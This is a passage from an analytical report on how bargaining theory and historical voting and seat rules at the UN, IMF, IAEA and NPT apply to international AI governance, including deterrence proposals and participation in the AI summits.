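Such transfers are risky for whoever makes them because the recipient can use them to demand more in the next negotiation. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to do this. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which the two sides can avoid war if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, which makes the problem look more manageable. In AI, chips are therefore easier to bargain over than the weights of a frontier model. A government can allow chip sales in batches and stop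 if the buyer breaks its word, but it can't take back weights it has already handed over.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

Many theorists have been optimistic about cooperation between states that expect to deal with each other for a long time. A state that shoots down a rival's spy satellite would soon lose its own, so both leave the satellites alone. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states must first choose one of many possible agreements. If they expect the agreement to last, they have more reason to hold out for one that favours them.

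Suppose there are two drafts of an AI treaty that will expire on a fixed date. A state would get a payoff of 0.4 a year under one draft, 0.6 under the other, and nothing until it signs. If the treaty expires in two years, the state does better by accepting the worse draft now than by waiting a year for the better one. If it expires in twenty, the state gains by holding out for up to six years, provided the other side gives in. Both sides may hold out for this reason, which leaves them without a treaty in the meantime.

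Patience can also make a commitment problem worse. Tingley, a political scientist who ran experiments on bargaining under shifting power, argues that the more a state values the future, the more reason it has to fight before its position declines. In the two-round model, a leader with a *d* of 0.5 would never act alone, because the first round's benefit would satisfy it.

Negotiators face a dilemma over how long AI rules should last. A review after three years would lower the stakes and might make it easier to agree on who gets which votes. But it would also give whichever members were stronger by then a chance to rewrite the rules, and a leading state that wanted protection against its own decline would foresee this.

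### Why leaders accept limits and others join

John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of major wars sometimes limit their own power because their advantage is temporary. A winner can use some of that advantage to build institutions that will still serve its interests after it declines. Weaker states accept the arrangement because the rules also restrain the winner, making it less likely to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. He thought that democracies are better at making such bargains because outsiders can follow their debates and their commitments are harder to undo.

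Ikenberry's argument implies that the United States should be seeking binding AI rules now, while it has most of the world's compute. Since January 2025 it has mostly done the opposite. One possible explanation is that American officials don't expect to lose the lead, so they see no need for rules that would protect the country's interests after a decline. Another is that they doubt any institution would restrain China. Ikenberry may still be right about what a declining leader would want, but we can't use his argument to determine whether a government believes it is declining.

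In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber described a much less friendly path to cooperation, in which a few powerful states can go ahead by themselves and make the old situation unavailable to everyone else. Mexico, for instance, had lived with its existing access to the American market until Canada obtained better terms in 1988. Mexico then had to compete with Canada on worse terms, and it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement. A country whose position was worth 5 before a group existed might now have to choose between 4 inside the group and 2 outside, so it joins voluntarily and is still worse off than before.

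Membership is therefore poor evidence of what a government wants. A country might join Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, because it likes the rules or because it fears losing its suppliers. In Gruber's account, newcomers also have little influence on the basic design, since the founders could go ahead without them. But this only works if the founders have something that others can't easily get elsewhere, and cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken any group whose main attraction is access to AI.

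### The veil of uncertainty

States may also agree on fair rules because they don't know how the rules will affect them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the *veil of uncertainty* in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the uncertainty is real. Rawls asked people to imagine that they didn't know their place in society.

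Suppose each of two states has an even chance of being the stronger one in ten years. Under one rule the stronger state will get 0.9 and the weaker 0.1, and under another they will get 0.6 and 0.4. Both rules give each state 0.5 on average, so uncertainty about who will be stronger is a reason to choose the fairer rule only if the states dislike the risk of getting 0.1 more than they value the chance of getting 0.9. This is plausible if getting 0.1 means a state loses control over its security, but a government that likes to gamble might still choose the first rule.

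Brennan and Buchanan expected lasting rules to be fairer, since people know less about their distant future. Fearon's argument implies that lasting rules are also harder to negotiate. Which effect is stronger depends on how much each state thinks it knows about its future position. In AI, many states can predict their position fairly well. The United States and China can expect to remain among the leaders, and most developing countries have little prospect of training frontier models soon, so they all know whether a limit on training would constrain them.

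States are less able to predict whether they will gain or lose from rules on accidents than from rules on frontier training. Few people would have predicted the incident with Australia's health database, and no government knows where the next one will happen. States that may be either the source or the victim have a reason to accept equal duties to warn and help each other. Agreeing on rules early, as Dafoe recommended in 2018, is therefore still possible for incidents, though it is probably too late for frontier training.

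### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In 1944, two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within about four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies what happened next and what it implies for technologies such as AI.

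The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written largely by scientists and other experts for the State Department, proposed a UN authority that would own all the material for atomic bombs and run every dangerous facility. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would inherit them all if the system collapsed. This would have addressed the commitment problem by making each country less vulnerable if another broke its promise.

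Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN negotiations, made the plan tougher. He wanted to punish violators, possibly with atomic attack, and to remove the veto of the Security Council's permanent members in atomic matters. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Moscow's counterproposal reversed the order and kept the veto. The treaty would ban atomic weapons, and members would destroy them within three months.

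Each side wanted the other to take the greatest risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans could have learned where the Soviet facilities were and then withdrawn from the agreement, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before they could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. Inspections would not have solved this easily, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for an attack.

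Baruch made the veto his central issue, although critics at the time, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, saw that it hardly mattered. If a country violated the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of any UN vote. In December 1946 the plan received ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. A state negotiating about AI could make Baruch's mistake by focusing on voting rules for a body that couldn't enforce anything.

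According to the model, the United States would then have been tempted to attack before its monopoly ended. Several American generals favoured using force, and by one listener's account so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. But the temptation was weaker than it seems in hindsight. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to aim them, so *p* was low. Its planners also underestimated *D*. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

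Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several other reasons too. Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, many American officials supported it only weakly, and the two countries were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that the commitment problem alone prevents agreement. The talks also show how a contest between two powers can sideline other countries. When the American secretary of state bargained directly with Moscow in late 1945, he offended Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, and offended France even more.

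### Preventive sabotage of AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state sought dominance through *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

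In the two-round model, China would then be in the leader's position despite being behind in AI, because it would have more power before an American breakthrough than after it. The threat of sabotage partly substitutes for a binding promise, because if neither state can finish a bid for dominance, neither has to trust the other to use dominance kindly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such deterrence would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does.

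The critics mainly doubt that the proposal would work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that each country has to observe the other's progress, which is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a data centre but not a better algorithm. A state that can't tell how close its rival is may attack too early or too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly says that deterrence depends on others being able to detect a given level of progress in time to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the proposal lacks clear rules of engagement, a serious flaw because a government might treat the sabotage of a data centre as an act of war.

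Sabotage can also only provide stability if it remains possible. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become well protected against hacking and covert attack, only missiles will be left as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Defending the proposal in AI Frontiers, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that superintelligence would create these tensions with or without it. That is a good reason to expect rivals to consider sabotage, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage for stability, since a real danger may still be a poor basis for policy.

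MAIM would also leave most countries without a voice. The states able to sabotage a frontier project would decide which projects warranted sabotage. American companies run many data centres abroad, so a country such as the United Arab Emirates could host a target without having any say in the rules.

Other proposals try to make the stronger state's promise more believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles:

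- The gains from breaking the promise could be enormous, so penalties that would deter a government today might look trivial later. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.
- The government's aims could change. The reversal of American AI policy within days of Trump's inauguration shows how quickly this can happen, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the president who makes it.

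Patell and Guest are more hopeful about measures that would make the abuse of power difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also think uncertainty helps, because a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States will get that power, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. In the two-round model, a leader that fears a fall of 0.5 acts alone only if it is more than about 69% sure the fall will happen, so a promise doesn't have to be perfectly credible to prevent a conflict.

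### Where AI departs from the model

The model has two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. But in AI, companies build the most capable systems, and a promise by the US government may not bind them unless Congress turns it into law. Rival states may not distinguish between these companies and their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind as an extension of the American state. Domestic politics also affects what governments offer each other. President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Powell also shows that two countries can end up at war because factions within one of them can't make binding deals with each other.

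A third state can undo a bargain between two others. If the United States and China limited their own frontier AI training, a developer in France or the Gulf might catch up, which would give Washington and Beijing a reason to include other countries in the agreement. Middle powers therefore have a better chance of a voice than in the two-player model, but only if they could plausibly build frontier systems or supply the chips for them.

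The model also includes only one shift, of a known size. But estimates of how far China trails the United States already differ, and China might fall further behind or take the lead. There could also be many shifts. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no such plateau for AI. A promise large enough to cover the next breakthrough might be too small for the one after it.

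If the size of the shift is unknown, decisions depend on what leaders believe about it. According to RAND's research on preventive attack, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and whoever succeeds first will stay ahead. A government that boasts it will soon dominate AI permanently may therefore increase its risk of being attacked, whether or not the boast is true.

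The last assumption that fits poorly is that the benefit is fixed. A larger benefit can make sharing harder. If AI raises the total in round two from 1 to 1.5 regardless of who leads, agreement fails once *D* exceeds about 0.23 instead of 0.34, because there is more to divide in the round when the leader will be weak.

The benefit of acting alone could also disappear. Suppose that acting alone in round one carries an 11% chance of an accident that destroys everything in both rounds, and that waiting avoids it. For a leader expecting a fall of 0.5, acting alone is then worth 1.08 and waiting 1.09, so the leader waits without any binding promise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. But the leader waits only if they believe in the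 danger. A president who considers it a hoax would put the chance near zero and act alone, even if Chinese leaders put it well above 11%.

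## How seat and voting rules respond when power moves

A state that expects to decline wants to keep its votes after it weakens, and a weak state wants a hearing that stronger members can't take away. International bodies have tried to meet such demands in four main ways: naming privileged members, giving every member an equal vote, calculating votes with a formula, and reserving seats for the members with the most advanced technology. Some of these arrangements are about eighty years old, so we can see what happened to them when power shifted.

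### Permanent seats on the Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 made China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent members of the Security Council. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. Each permanent member can veto any decision that isn't procedural. Each can also veto an amendment to the Charter, so none can lose its seat against its will.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the main Allied powers of the Second World War, and the list has not changed since. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy 2017) compares this list with an index of national capability that combines military, industrial and population data. By that index, Japan has outranked France and the United Kingdom since roughly the 1970s. In 2010, Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2% and Russia 1.6%.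 China alone now pays about a fifth, so its seat fits its weight much better than it used to, though nobody designed the rule to achieve this.

The Security Council's only enlargement came after decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten. China, then represented by the government in Taipei, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the other two abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, and it took effect in August 1965. The new states had little money or military strength, but there were many of them, and the permanent members were competing for their friendship. The five also kept their vetoes, although even when they all agreed, they now needed the votes of four elected members to pass a resolution, up from two.

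### Equal votes in the General Assembly

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so a shift in power does not change how votes are distributed, but the creation of new states does. The Assembly had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. States with less than a tenth of the world's people could in theory form the two-thirds majority needed for important questions.

Powerful states respond to unfavourable voting rules mostly by using money or by leaving. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut American payments unless the UN gave larger contributors more votes on the budget. The Assembly kept equal votes, but the next year it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the biggest contributors an informal way to block it. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the United States got voting rules changed in its favour by threatening to withdraw funding, according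 to an interview with Lipscy in Stanford News, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, refused a similar demand. Lipscy recounts that in 1984 the United States objected to paying the largest share of the budget while other members regularly outvoted it. It asked for a rule that decisions must have the support of major contributors, and when UNESCO refused, it left for nearly twenty years. The United States left again at the end of 2018 and had not rejoined when members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Small states had an equal vote on that text, but the United States, which has the most frontier AI developers, had no part in adopting it.

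### The IMF's formula and the American veto

Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pays in a *quota*, and its votes depend mostly on the quota's size. Since 2008 the IMF has used a formula to calculate what each quota should be. The formula gives 50% weight to the size of the member's economy, 30% to its openness, 15% to how much its trade and capital flows vary, and 5% to its reserves, and then slightly compresses the differences between members. But members negotiate the actual quotas, so the result is only a guide. China's share under the formula would be about twice its actual share.

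The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists China's share of quotas as 6.40% and Japan's as 6.47%, although China's economy is more than four times as large. Krasner took this kind of lag as evidence that institutions do more than reflect power.

Changing quotas at the IMF takes 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change alone. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on a reform that would move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies and raise China's share from 4% to 6.4%. The US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016.

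Congress can also delay a reform that takes no voting share from the United States. In December 2023, IMF members agreed to raise all quotas by half, which leaves every member's share the same. The increase needs the written consent of members with 85% of quotas. By October 2025, 132 members had consented, but they held only 72.78%. The United States holds about 17.4%, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

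The governors also asked for ideas by June 2025 on how to realign the shares, including through a new formula. By April 2026, the IMF had eight principles for future talks, the Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026), but no formula. Under one principle, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while "avoiding excessive change" in any single review. Bessent also wants a new formula, but members disagree about who should gain from it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024), a main obstacle is that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China much more influence.

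Tying votes to payments is also expensive for poor countries. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) estimates that a given share of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries 26 times as much, relative to the size of their economies, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries hold about 70% of the votes. The paper also finds that about 67% of IMF lending goes to countries closely aligned with the G7, while about 20% of UN funds go to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members. This is some evidence that votes bring material benefits, but Druschke and Nievas caution that it doesn't establish causation, and the IMF and the UN also fund very different things.

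### Why votes and voting power differ

A member with twice as many votes doesn't necessarily have twice as much power. The *Banzhaf index*, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in 1965, measures how often a member's votes decide the result. Suppose a body has four members, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 60. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every group of members that has at least 60 votes.
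2. In each group, find the members without which it would fall below 60.
3. Count how often each member is decisive in this way, and divide by the total.

| Winning group | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

A is decisive five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power. If C rose to 29 votes and B fell to 21, these shares would not change, so C could spend years negotiating for nine more votes and gain prestige but no power.

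Leech (1998), in *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, applied this method to every year of the IMF's history to 1996. For ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority, the United States had 33% of the votes in 1946 but more than 43% of the power. By 1996 it had 18% of the votes and just over 21% of the power. Britain had over 15% of the votes in 1946 but at most 12% of the power. Leech also notes that Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of the European Economic Community before 1973 but no power. The other five members all had even numbers of votes and a decision needed 12, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

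A very high threshold makes power more equal among the larger members. If the imaginary body required 85 votes instead of 60, A, B and C would each have a third of the power and D none. A would gain a veto, but so would B and C. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain at the IMF's founding, warned the Americans that the special majority they wanted would also let small groups of countries block them. Leech concludes that Keynes was right, and current quotas support this. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.82% of quotas, just short of what they would need to block a quota increase. Adding Egypt, which joined the BRICS group in 2024, brings their share to 15.25%, which is enough.

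The same method shows that enlarging the Security Council raised the elected members' combined share of power from 9.5% to 16.5%, assuming every member votes yes or no. But that share was split among more members, so each one's share rose only from 1.59% to 1.65%, compared with 16.7% for each permanent member.

The index treats all combinations of members as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. The IMF also rarely takes formal votes. Leech replies that members reach consensus knowing who would win a vote, so the formal rules still affect the bargaining. His argument is persuasive for a body that can vote when consensus fails, but the index does not measure the influence of those who set the agenda or write the draft.

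### Seats for the technically advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Every year, the outgoing Board gives seats on the new 35-member Board to the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of nuclear raw materials. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the outgoing Board also gives a seat to that region's most advanced member. The agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members.

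The same countries keep returning under this rule, even though it is formally the most responsive of the four because a state could gain or lose its seat within a year. The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", and the governments that decide are often judging themselves. When China joined in 1984, members agreed to raise the number of top seats from nine to ten, so none of the existing nine had to give up its seat.

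The IAEA's Board did remove one member. In 1977 it gave Africa's seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which still had the continent's most advanced nuclear industry but whose apartheid government most members wanted to isolate. The decision shows that a technical criterion leaves room for a political choice when there is no agreed way to measure it. Enlarging the Board is harder than replacing a member. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an increase to 43 seats, but a quarter of a century later too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect.

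The regional seats have worked better as a guarantee, because they keep Africa and Latin America on the Board even if none of their countries is in the world's top ten, however power shifts among the leaders. But the benefit is uneven, because one country can hold a region's seat for decades while its neighbours compete for elected seats.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date and its extension

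Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country can gain that status later. China qualified because it first tested a bomb in October 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty doesn't bind two of the countries it was most meant to restrain.

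One large advantage of the date over a rule that rewards capability is that no country can gain the privileged status by building and testing a nuclear bomb. The drafters therefore accepted that the list would become outdated, to avoid encouraging the spread of nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany were among the states unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever on terms they might regret. Under the compromise, the parties would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

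This gave states without nuclear weapons unusual influence in 1995, because they were the majority and the nuclear powers badly wanted an indefinite extension. The non-nuclear states agreed to it without a vote, and in return they got stronger regular reviews, a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist. Once the extension was permanent, the non-nuclear states that had supported it could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to deliver. A series of shorter extensions would have preserved that threat, but with a greater risk of losing the treaty.

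### What limited duration is good for

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) coded a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement has an end date. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones do. This is surprising if one thinks that states make promises credible mainly by limiting their own future choices.

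States may put time limits on agreements as a form of insurance. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) uses a formal model to predict that states will choose limited duration more often when they are more uncertain about the future or more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is costly. Koremenos reports that the data strongly support all three predictions.

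A simple example shows why. Suppose two states expect an agreement to be worth 3 a year to each of them for ten years. Soon after they sign, an unforeseen change makes it worth 8 a year to one and −2 to the other, and neither knows in advance which it will be. They can sign for all ten years, or sign for two and then pay 4 each to renegotiate and restore the even split:

| | If the change helps | If the change hurts | Average |
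|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no renegotiation | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| Two years, then renegotiation | 36 | 16 | 26 |

A state that cares only about the average prefers the permanent agreement, while one that can't tolerate the bad outcome gives up 4 on average to avoid it. The permanent agreement may also be less durable than it looks, because a state losing 2 a year has a strong reason to break it.

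The example assumes that the two states will split the benefits evenly again after two years. If the change has also made the winner stronger, it may insist on keeping most of its gains, and the insurance will then protect the loser least when it most needs protection. Many of the agreements in the sample are also bilateral, and renegotiating among 190 governments would be much harder. The evidence is therefore a better guide to a deal such as the US–China incident channel than to the constitution of a world AI body.

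### Do bodies adjust faster when members can go elsewhere?

Lipscy attributes the differences between institutions to the competition they face. Many kinds of donor can provide development aid, so a dissatisfied member of an aid bank can credibly threaten to put its money elsewhere. A rival to the IMF would need huge funds at short notice, access to sensitive financial information, and enough members to provide political cover for harsh loan conditions, so a dissatisfied IMF member has few outside options. The theory predicts that bodies facing competition will either adjust quickly or lose members, while bodies without competition can stay unfair for decades and still matter.

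The main test compares the IMF with the World Bank. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* describes them as having identical membership and internal rules but facing very different competition. In 1980, Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF votes, according to Stanford News. From the early 1980s, it campaigned for more votes in both institutions and threatened to withhold money. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place at the IMF until the early 1990s, when it shared that position with Germany.

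China's record fits the theory less well. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025), the World Bank's 2010 reform raised China's share of votes from 2.77% to 4.42%, an increase of about 60%. The IMF's reform of the same year raised China's quota share by about the same proportion, but didn't take effect until 2016. The World Bank raised China's share again in 2018, to about 5.7%, while IMF shares have hardly changed since 2016. The World Bank has therefore adjusted sooner and more often, as Lipscy expects, but China still has a slightly larger share of the votes at the IMF. Vestergaard and Wade argue that World Bank votes should have shifted roughly in line with the rise of low- and middle-income economies since the early 1990s. They did not, partly because existing shareholders have the right to buy enough new shares to maintain their share of the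 votes.

A capital increase at the World Bank needs 75% of the votes, while a change in IMF quotas needs 85%, which is also a problem for the claim that the two have identical rules. The United States alone can block the quota change but not the capital increase. This difference in thresholds could explain part of what Lipscy attributes to competition.

The other cases are suggestive but harder to interpret. In 1926 the League of Nations adjusted to a rising power by giving Germany a permanent Council seat, but it refused one to Brazil, which left over the decision and never came back. At UNESCO, the American departure was costly, but members kept equal votes. Lipscy's theory allows for this because it says that such a body will either adjust or decline. That makes the theory hard to refute, and it would be more useful if it predicted which outcome to expect.

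ICANN, which manages internet domain names, is closer to the IMF. Domain names work properly only if everyone uses the same system, so governments that disliked American control had no good alternative. In 2005 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, wrote that developing countries felt left out of internet governance. The United States kept its authority until 2016, then gave it up voluntarily.

A research group at the Center for Advanced Studies in Munich, CAS (2020), objects that theories like Lipscy's assume challengers always bargain with threats. Challengers can also shame an institution's defenders by holding them to their own principles, which depends less on having outside options. This explanation fits the Security Council's enlargement at least as well as Lipscy's does, since newly independent states had no alternative institution to turn to. But those states gained only elected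 seats, so argument seems more likely to succeed when the powerful have to give up little.

### The four rules in a fast-moving AI body

Suppose that four states, A, B, C and D, found an AI body, and that their 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes match their shares of AI capability. Within a year, C makes a breakthrough and A falls behind, so the capability shares become 20, 30, 40 and 10. Whether and how the votes change depends on the body's voting rule.

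If A and B have permanent vetoes, they keep them when power moves, and C has no veto even though it is the strongest member. C can be outvoted on limits for its own models, so it will probably ignore the body or leave. In reality, the obvious candidates for permanent seats are the United States and China, and their seats would go out of date slowly. A third permanent seat would be much riskier, since South Korea can rank first or third among four middle powers depending on the index used.

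If all four have equal votes, nothing changes either, but D is safe because its voice doesn't depend on keeping up with the others. The risk is that C and the other producers make decisions about frontier models elsewhere, as the United States has done with some of its chip policy.

A formula would follow the change, but how fast depends on the review. If members review votes every year and allow nobody to gain or lose more than five at a time, in the spirit of the IMF's warning against excessive change, the Banzhaf shares with a threshold of 60 are:

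| | Votes (A, B, C, D) | Power (A, B, C, D), in twelfths |
|---|---|---|
| At founding | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 5, 3, 3, 1 |
| First review | 35, 30, 25, 10 | 5, 3, 3, 1 |
| Second review | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| Third review | 25, 30, 35, 10 | 3, 3, 5, 1 |
| Fourth review | 20, 30, 40, 10 | 3, 3, 5, 1 |

C gains votes at the first review but no power, and it takes three years to become the strongest member. By then another country may be ahead. D has 10 votes throughout, but it loses all its power at the second review and regains it at the third because of a contest between other countries. A small state would therefore be wise to ask for a guaranteed share of power, or a rule that some decisions need a majority of members as well as a majority of votes, rather than just a fixed number of votes.

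Reviewing votes every three months would let C catch up in nine months. But it would give members a reason to renegotiate whenever a new model came out, and the measured gap between American and Chinese models can change by several points in a month. National ratification would make quarterly changes impossible. The IMF took 61 months to put its 2010 reform into effect, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. To change votes every quarter, an AI body would have to let the changes take effect automatically, which parliaments may refuse to accept.

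Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation founded in 1964 and later privatised, provides a precedent for adjusting voting power automatically. From 1973 it based members' investment shares, and with them their votes, on how much they used its satellites, and recalculated them regularly. Use was easy to measure because members paid for it. AI capability is harder to measure, and a government could raise its score by training models to do well on the chosen tests.

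Giving seats to the most advanced members would produce the sharpest changes. If the two leaders get seats, C replaces A after a year, and A goes from full membership to none. A fraction of a point could decide a seat, so members would fight over the tests. The body could reduce this instability by requiring a challenger to stay ahead for a year or two. If the outgoing members chose their successors, as at the IAEA, A would also vote on its own removal.

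A worse problem is that awarding seats for the ability to build advanced models would encourage the race the body is meant to restrain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this incentive with its cutoff date. One remedy is to define technical standing by the ability to test models and investigate incidents instead of the ability to build models. A country could then earn a seat through a good testing institute, which costs far less than a frontier model. Regional seats modeled on the IAEA's would help states that can't afford even that, though South Africa and Brazil, the only countries on their continents where the Oxford census found AI compute, would probably hold those seats for a long time.

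Much also depends on what happens when members can't agree on how to revise voting shares. At the IMF the old shares remain in force, so the members they favour can wait. An AI body could instead set an expiry date for its founding votes and revert to equal votes if members can't agree on new ones. The strongest members would then have the most reason to reach a deal quickly. But they might refuse to join on those terms, and a body that regulates frontier models can do very little without them.

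## Who has had a seat at the AI summits and in the UN bodies

The main AI forums founded since 2023 don't take binding votes, so governments haven't yet had to fight over voting shares. The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, and each guest decides whether to endorse the summit's statement. Every UN member can join the UN's new dialogue on AI, but it can't adopt rules.

### The summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

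The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was small. Britain, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The only African states among them were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the only Latin American ones were Brazil and Chile. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China despite objections within his own party, and China signed. On the second day, Sunak gathered a smaller group to discuss testing models before release. Ten countries and the EU joined the resulting statement, but China and the African and Latin American guests did not.

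The Bletchley attendees also commissioned a series of scientific reports. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote it had the final say over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from a larger group met the next day, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed their statement. China attended the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement.

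France invited around a hundred countries to Paris in February 2025 and made India co-chair. The final statement was mostly about open and accessible AI, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused. The new American government disliked regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

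India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Only one of its seven working groups dealt mainly with safety, while the others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. The United States was among them, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

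| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | China, from the second-day statement on testing | Misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Access, jobs and sustainability |
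| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI states | Development and access |

The number of signatories roughly tripled in a little over two years, while the texts moved away from frontier risk. The hosts' priorities probably explain more of this change than the number of participants does. Hosts set most of the agenda before a summit begins, and France and India both wanted investment and wide access to AI. Wider participation also doesn't readily explain the two refusals to sign in Paris, since both came from rich states that had been at Bletchley. The United States could sign in New Delhi because the declaration committed it to very little.

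Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, about a month after the UN's dialogue on AI meets in New York.

### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

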